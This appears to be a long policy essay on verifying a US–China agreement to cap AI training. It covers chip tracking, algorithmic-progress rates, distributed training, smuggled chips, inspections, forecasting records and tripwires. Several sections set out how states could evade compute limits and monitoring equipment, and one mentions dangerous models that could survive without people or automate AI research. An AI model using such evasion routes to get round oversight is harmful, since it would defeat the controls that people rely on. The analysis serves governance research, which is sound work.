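The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the inspections. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but without this rule developers could get around the limits by finding better methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough that governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

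The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. The need for both countries' approval could become a serious weakness, because the limits have to keep falling if training methods improve, and either country could block a reduction.

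In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately. They acknowledged that the political will did not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They therefore suggested starting with transparency measures and moving to the full agreement in stages.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who helped write the draft, has since listed fifteen developments that could make such an agreement unworkable. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

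| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Cheating the monitoring equipment |
| Keeping training limits effective | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference | Distributed training; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | | |
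| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, governments may refuse inspections of military data centres, and a state that expects a ban may stockpile chips. The danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, so it can grow even while the hidden share of the world's stock shrinks.

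Better algorithms weaken training limits gradually, but a new kind of AI could weaken them suddenly. Running an existing model for much longer on each problem could also do so, although this may take so many chips that inspectors would notice.

Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove it has deleted every copy, so an agreement would have to cover inference as well as training. Covering inference is much harder because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can automate enough AI research to produce a catastrophic successor, even if it could do little harm itself.

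Most of the political obstacles look easier to reverse, but they can lead to changes that are hard to reverse. If a government refuses inspections, other countries cannot rule out a secret project there, and such a project may train a dangerous model. A refusal also lets untracked chips accumulate. Finding them later takes more intrusive inspections, which governments are even less willing to accept.

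Barnett describes a similar loop in research. If the limits on research fail, algorithms improve, and someone may train a dangerous model with less computing power. If that model can do AI research, limits on human researchers become much less effective.

Barnett also admits that none of these developments has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments may discover a threshold only after they have crossed it. He therefore wants them to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring equipment, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China.

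Uncertainty about where the threshold lies is a good argument for measures that require little sacrifice and keep the choice open, such as records of who owns large numbers of chips. It is a much weaker argument for banning large training runs now, although Scher and colleagues use it that way. The uncertainty doesn't show that the threshold is close, and a ban lasting decades would mean giving up a great deal.

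### How long a small cluster stays harmless

Part of the answer can be calculated by anyone willing to guess how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Suppose it needs 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Sixteen hidden chips do 2 × 10^23 in a year, so they fall short by a factor of 500. If better methods divide the requirement by r every year, the shortfall disappears after

t = ln(500) / ln(r) years

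The training run itself then takes another year.

Estimates of r vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues put it at about three, using models from 2012 to 2023, and MIRI's draft relies on that figure. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

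Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer data. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and assumed that it depends on training compute, F, as follows:

C = k · ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation use the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This factor is very sensitive to k, and ranges from one to fifty depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate it.

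Two other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found between 16 and 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It measured how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. This rate applies to a secret project that copies a dangerous model already in use elsewhere. A project that has to invent the methods itself would progress more slowly.

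Small clusters may also miss many of the gains from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains to two changes: the move to an early form of the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Both help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25 FLOP.

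Epoch AI uses the same research to calculate a yearly factor of 2.23 at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount of computation the sixteen chips do in a year. But the experiments behind this figure used at most 10^18 FLOP, and they left out better data and later stages of training.

| The requirement falls each year by a factor of | Basis | Years until 16 chips are enough, from 10^26 | From 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
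| 1.5 | Invented, for effective limits on research | 15.3 | 21.0 |
| 2.23 | Epoch AI's calculation for small runs | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| 3 | Models from 2012 to 2023 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 60 | MIRI's highest estimate | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The rate of progress matters more than the guess about how much compute a dangerous model needs. If the model needs ten times as much as guessed, this adds about two years if progress is a factor of three per year, and seven months if it is a factor of 60. The rates come mostly from a time when people did nearly all the research. Cotra and others now find that AI is speeding up the research, which makes the faster rates in the lower rows of the table more plausible unless governments restrict that research.

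The starting figure of 10^26 may also be too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this total includes the later stages of training, and calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One commenter replied that the company's strongest models may still have used more. If a dangerous model needs only 10^25, sixteen chips would be enough after 2.2 years at a factor of six.

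Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but at a factor of three per year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and below two after two years. The rule would soon apply to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Their proposal restricts research to avoid this outcome, and the first row of the table shows how much time the restrictions could gain.

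Assuming a steady rate also leaves out the risk of a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself. With sixteen chips and a requirement that otherwise falls threefold a year, another discovery of that size would shorten the remaining time by almost two years, perhaps without warning.

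### Many small clusters, or one large one

The calculation assumes that the sixteen chips work alone. In distributed training, computers in different places train one model together and exchange results over a network. If someone linked 500 clusters of 16 chips without losing speed, they could do 10^26 FLOP in a year with today's methods. At the 2025 price, those 8,000 chips would cost $250 million. If slow connections halved the chips' speed, the project would need 1,000 clusters and $500 million, which many governments could afford.

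MIRI's draft already prohibits this, because chips that work together count as a single cluster wherever they are. But these chips are hard to find. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted number of chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. He concedes that a competent adversary might hide the transfers. Leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research that makes distributed training more efficient.

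A government that wanted to cheat would probably try to hide a much larger cluster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the median is right, a cluster of all those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days. The times in the table therefore apply only after inspectors have found every large cluster.

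### Why Plan A allows more than a decade

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about how long an agreement could hold. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly limit AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, the two countries control the supply of new chips together, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The project expects them to find 98.5% of all chips.

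Alexander reports that the monitoring tools would take one or two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly estimates that inspectors could verify rules for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

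*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how such tools might work. Devices on the network cables record evidence of what the chips are doing, and the system keeps it confidential. Several independent machines then repeat some of the calculations to check the record. Other measures include wiping the chips' memory and accounting for all the resources in the building. The overview is still a working paper, and Barnett warns that monitoring has to withstand attacks by states before anyone can rely on it.

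Plan A's forecasters calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. But 1.5% of Nvidia's 2026 output alone is about 345,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in nine days. The estimate must therefore depend on assumptions other than the number of chips.

One difference is in their goals. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, whereas Plan A is meant to keep a secret project from overtaking the legal ones. Under Plan A the legal projects continue to grow, so a secret project has to grow faster than they do to catch up. In one version of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million.

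The assumption about research matters even more. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team explains that methods leak to secret projects but chips don't. Plan A therefore holds back better methods and gets most of its progress from more chips.

A secret project with one four-hundredth of the world's chips would need methods 400 times as efficient as everyone else's to match their combined effective compute. If the legal projects' methods and the number of chips stay fixed, a secret project that improves its methods 1.5-fold a year on its own would close the gap in roughly 15 years, while one that improves them threefold a year would take about five and a half. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore plausible if secret researchers progress slowly with few chips and little outside help, and otherwise too long.

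Plan A also assumes an early start. The team member says things look very good if the agreement begins a year before AI can replace a company's programmers, but secret projects are much more worrying if the agreement begins after that point. AI that can replace programmers should arrive before the superhuman AI researcher that the group now expects in 2027. On that forecast, the favourable starting date is now or already past, but the monitoring tools are still one or two years away.

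The estimate of hidden chips also depends on timing. The forecasters assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and their 80% interval for the hidden share is 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Longer negotiations would give China more time to hide chips. The project's members say they had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

Plan A would make AI research public so that outsiders can judge companies' safety claims. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers would probably discover and publish a method that needs only modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow the improvement of methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

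Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not save the agreement either, because if the American and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other knowing. A third suggestion was to let methods improve but sharply restrict the supply of chips, which its proponent thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Researchers would then have fewer chips for experiments, and there would be less unused computing power for a sudden jump if the agreement collapsed. But any hidden chips would become more dangerous each year as methods improved.

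### How long an agreement takes to negotiate

Past arms control agreements took between two and twelve years from the first talks to taking effect.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed or concluded | Took effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | August 2019 |
| START (long-range nuclear weapons) | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | December 2009 |
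| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear agreement | March 2013 | July 2015 | January 2016 | The United States left in May 2018 |

START took so long partly because the Soviet Union walked out of the talks for more than a year and then broke up before the treaty took effect. Negotiators finished New START in about a year because they could build on START's definitions and inspections. An agreement on AI has no such predecessor, so New START's timeline is an optimistic model for it.

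If formal talks on AI began in January 2027 and took as long as the talks with Iran, they would end in May 2029. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model fell by a factor of six a year, it would fall about 65-fold during the talks. The table gives three and a half years before sixteen hidden chips would be enough to train such a model, and just over one of those years would remain. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 60 a year, sixteen chips would be enough before the talks ended. An interim deal, like the one reached with Iran in 2013, could reduce the risk of this delay. It might freeze the largest training runs and require both countries to declare their main data centres while the talks continue.

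The two governments have barely begun to work towards an agreement on AI training. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

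None of this limits training or allows inspections. But a regular dialogue gives technical experts somewhere to begin, and the think tank IFP recommends using it to prepare verification measures before either government decides it wants a treaty. That would shorten the lead time without committing either side to a pause.

Political will for an agreement may grow as AI becomes more disruptive, possibly during the same years in which an agreement becomes harder to verify. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), governments were less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, though this might change as the risks became more pressing. The Plan A team member also expects an agreement to become more politically viable over time, but worries that this will happen too late.

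### Whether inspections are enough

Some critics of Plan A doubt that China would keep its word even if inspections worked. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain from signing and running a secret project even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. If so, the United States would be giving up part of its lead for several years of safety research, expecting China to cheat a little and eventually leave the agreement. That could still be reasonable, provided the cheating stays small and researchers use the time well.

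The critics are right that detection alone doesn't deter anyone. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if nobody notices and a penalty P if someone does, and inspectors notice with probability d. Cheating then pays on average if

(1 − d) × G > d × P

If cheating brings a gain of 10 and has a 90% chance of being detected, a penalty of a little over 1 is enough to deter it. If other governments will not impose any penalty, a country can expect to gain from cheating unless detection is certain. Better monitoring raises the chance of detection, but the penalty depends on what other governments are willing to do. In the 1980s, for example, American officials knew about Pakistan's nuclear programme and kept sending aid. Plan A tries to build in a penalty by putting each country's newest computers where the other can reach them.

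A country can also leave the agreement openly, and other governments then need enough time to respond before it trains something dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this time could be short, because their draft keeps the chips in working order so that people can still use existing AI. A data centre like the one at Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose most of the benefits of AI in the meantime.

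Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But the way such agreements ended is less encouraging. New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though it said it would respect the limits until the treaty expired. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal while inspections were working and the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

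## How reliable judgments about closing windows have been

Officials and scientists have warned since the 1940s that a chance to control some dangerous technology was about to disappear. Some of these warnings were wrong by decades. But counting how many warnings were right or wrong can mislead, because people may act on a warning and prevent the predicted outcome.

### Nuclear warnings

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975, China had joined the four, Israel almost certainly had, and India had tested a device. That made at most seven nuclear powers, and there are nine today.

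Kennedy had qualified his forecast of nuclear proliferation with "unless we are successful". Governments signed a partial test ban in August 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the United States protected its allies and pressed several of them not to build bombs. Without those efforts, his forecast might have come true. But forecasts at the time relied heavily on which countries had the scientists and industry to build a bomb, and most countries with that ability have never tried. Sweden gave up a serious programme in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on other weapons.

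American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, which tested its first nuclear bomb years before the date they considered most probable. Forecasters may underestimate how quickly a determined government can build a bomb and overestimate how many governments are determined to build one, though a few cases can't establish this.

Predictions of when Iran would build a nuclear bomb have been too early for more than forty years. In 1984, press reports citing West German intelligence put an Iranian bomb about two years away. In 1992, Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament, said it would take three to five years. In early 1995, American and Israeli officials estimated about five years. There is still no public evidence that Iran has built one.

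But others kept interfering with Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage destroyed centrifuges around 2010, and the 2015 agreement removed most of Iran's enriched uranium. US intelligence also concluded that Iran itself had halted its weapons design work in 2003. The predictions mixed the claim that Iran would become able to build a bomb with the claim that it would build one. The second claim was wrong, but the first was roughly right, if early, since by 2023 Iran could have made enough material for a bomb within weeks.

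### Scoring a warning that people acted on

Suppose experts issue ten warnings. Governments act on six, and none of those six disasters happens. They ignore the other four, and three of those disasters happen. The warnings come true 30% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when nobody acts. Even 75% may be too low for the six warnings governments acted on, because they may have ignored the weaker ones.

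It is easier to judge whether a warning was right when people responded to it differently. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, and programmers feared that these computers would fail when 99 became 00. The deadline was certain, and companies and governments worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for it. Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and had few serious failures. This suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had paid to repair.

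Forecasters can make scoring easier by stating what they assume about the response. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down, a late arrival shouldn't count as an error, but it will also be impossible to confirm the forecast.

### How the AI dates moved

The AI Futures Project has an unusually complete public record of its forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

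| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group moved its dates forward again, and its forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that such AI arrives before 2028.

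Journalists noticed the move to later dates but exaggerated it. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) described the group as backpedalling from a prediction of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explain in a note added to *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2029. Kokotajlo's median did move later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but comparing his old most likely year with his new median makes the shift look like almost four years.

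The group also scored its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The two results use different measures, so both can be right, but someone who saw only the first would have concluded that there was extra time.

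These revisions are large compared with the lead times of most policies. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to set up, and a government wants even odds of having it ready before AGI. Under Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, which had a median of December 2030, the government had until December 2028 to start. If the median is now around the beginning of 2028, the middle of the group's range, the government should have started around January 2026, the month of Kokotajlo's forecast.

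The early end of the forecasts was more useful. In August 2026, three forecasters estimated when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

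They disagreed by forty years about the late end of their forecasts but by only five months about the early end, which largely determines how late anyone can start and still have a 90% chance of success. However, they share a model and much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be. In August they had also been reassured that three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, but three months later everyone changed their forecast because of one METR report.

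Mowshowitz complains that many of these updates were overdue, since the AI companies had been describing their acceleration for months. That seems partly fair, but METR's evaluators had seen internal data that outsiders had not, and a company's statements about its own speed deserve some suspicion.

In November 2020, Kokotajlo also forecast the point of no return itself, giving it about a 50% chance of happening by 2030. The forecast may be impossible to score even in 2031, because people could still disagree about whether anyone had the power to change course.

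### An attempt to date the end of a treaty

In 2023, one forecaster asked whether the United States and China would have time to agree on limits to dangerous training runs. The forecaster started from a "risk awareness moment", after which policymakers are worried enough for extreme measures to become possible. The forecaster put the chance that this moment had already happened at 44% for the United States and slightly over half for China. If it had not, the forecaster gave a 60% chance that it would happen by 2026.

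Negotiations would then take about four years, a figure borrowed from another researcher whose 90% range was two to eight years. The agreement would probably come into force within six months, and inspections would take another six to twelve months to set up. The whole process would last five years or slightly more.

The forecaster thought the option would most likely close because the economy had become too entangled with AI to accept limits on it, and expected this to happen about two years before "transformative" AI, which would raise world economic growth from 2–3% to over 20% a year. A review of other forecasts put the median arrival of such AI at 2045. The forecaster concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of enough time, but this was an overall judgement, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps does not give that figure.

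Three years later, the arrival date looks like the weakest input. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the option closed in 2026, and even talks that began in 2023 would have finished too late. If it arrives in 2035, the option closes in 2033, and talks beginning in January 2027 could lead to inspections in the first half of 2032. An AI that outperforms experts may also take years to raise growth to 20%, which would leave more time.

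Whether the awareness moment has come is harder to judge. The talks that Trump and Xi have announced do not cover limits on training. That could mean the moment has not come, but the definition says only that extreme measures become possible, so it could also have come without anyone using it.

### Signals that a system is about to tip

If forecasts are this unstable, it would help to have a warning sign that appears before an option closes. Ecologists have found one for some systems, called critical slowing down. As a system nears a tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small shocks. A simple model is

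x(t + 1) = λ · x(t) + random shock

Here x is the distance from the normal state, and λ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. After three periods, a shock of 10 shrinks to 1.25 if λ is 0.5, but only to 7.3 if λ is 0.9. At λ = 1 the system no longer recovers. As λ approaches 1, the system's fluctuations grow, because their variance is proportional to 1/(1 − λ²), which is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5.

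In 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake to test whether warning signals would precede a shift in its food web. The signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. But Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that researchers who study only systems that collapsed can find such signals even when the collapse was due to chance.

The evidence from social systems is discouraging. In a 2016 study, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues looked for critical slowing down before major stock-market crashes and did not find it, although prices did become more variable. Treaties and export controls provide very little data compared with markets, which produce it every day.

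The method also assumes a system that keeps returning to a normal state while conditions change slowly. The number of untracked chips has no such state because it keeps growing. A theft of model weights may give no sign beforehand. Public concern about AI might rise after an incident and then fall back. Researchers could measure how quickly it fades, but nobody has shown that this rate predicts when the political will to act is gone for good.

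### Tripwires

AI companies have tried a more direct kind of warning, in which they name a dangerous capability in advance, test for it, and promise certain safeguards if a model has it. The first such policies appeared in late 2023. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) gave an early account of how to choose these "tripwires". Each should be a capability that AI might soon have, that could plausibly lead to very large damage, and that requires safeguards that are hard to prepare. His six candidates included guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, finding valuable software flaws much faster, and automating AI research.

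He also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be safe, but since no better test would exist, the company should assume a strong possibility that it was dangerous.

Companies have acted on some tripwires. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping with weapons. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest hacking models only to selected customers.

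The promises to slow down have fared worse. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main list of tracked risks and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued. Tripwires have therefore limited who can use a model more than they have limited how fast companies train the next one.

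The tripwire for automated research has been difficult to read as well as to enforce, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models showed.

A tripwire also has to come early enough to leave time to respond. Suppose models gain 15 points a year on some capability index, testing takes three months and putting safeguards in place takes another 21 months. The tripwire must then be at least 30 points below the dangerous level. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same tripwire gives one year of warning instead of two, and the safeguards are ready a year late.

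### Answers that come too late

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim that this number is precise. It reflects basic disagreements about what AI will be able to do and what it will want. He expects these to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

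This is a good reason not to make every policy wait for experts to agree, but a weaker argument for a pause in particular. A pause would help if researchers could settle their disagreements with a few more years. If settling them requires building the dangerous system, a pause delays the risk without reducing it, unless people use the time for something else, such as security. Some important questions also take less time to answer. For example, it took about five months to learn how soon an open-weight model would roughly match Claude Mythos Preview at hacking.

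### Whether to set deadlines

Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued against public deadlines in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). The year before, the UN's climate panel had described how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and campaigners turned this into "twelve years to save the planet". Asayama and colleagues feared that if the date passed without an obvious catastrophe, scientists would seem to have raised a false alarm. People might also decide that it was too late and give up, or accept risky emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

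In 2007 Rajendra Pachauri, chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, said that action after 2012 would be too late, but he gave no precise goal that would let anyone check this. Aengenheyster and colleagues later calculated a deadline of 2018 for limiting warming to 1.5 °C with moderate cuts, which would make his date six years early. For a 90% chance of meeting that limit, however, no starting date would have been early enough.

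Barnett draws nearly the opposite lesson from the lack of a clear threshold for AI, and wants governments to take inexpensive precautions now instead of waiting for a date. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Asayama and colleagues object to announcing a date, and a government can start recording who owns large numbers of chips without announcing one.

How early to act depends on what it sacrifices. Suppose acting a year earlier than necessary costs c, acting too late costs K, and h is the chance that an option still open today closes within the year. If that chance rises over time, a government should act as soon as

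h × K > (1 − h) × c

The table applies this rule to two invented forecasts with the same median. In the narrow one, the option is equally likely to close in year 5 or year 6. In the wide one, it is equally likely to close in any of the next ten years. In both, the measure takes effect immediately.

| Cost of each year too early | Loss from acting too late | Best start, narrow forecast | Best start, wide forecast |
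|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Year 5 | Now |
| 6 | 20 | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| 6 | 100 | Year 5 | Now |

With a wide forecast, a cheap measure should begin now, which supports Barnett's advice about chip records. The second row is less intuitive. There is a 60% chance that the option has already closed by the start of year 7, but starting now would lose 27 on average, more than the 20 lost by never acting. A ban on large training runs could belong in the second or third row, depending on how bad one expects the outcome to be without it. Someone who shares Irving's estimate would put it in the third.

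A false public deadline can also make people less willing to believe the next one, which is one of the risks of acting early. This matters more for a campaign that needs voters to accept a pause than for an agency that quietly trains inspectors.
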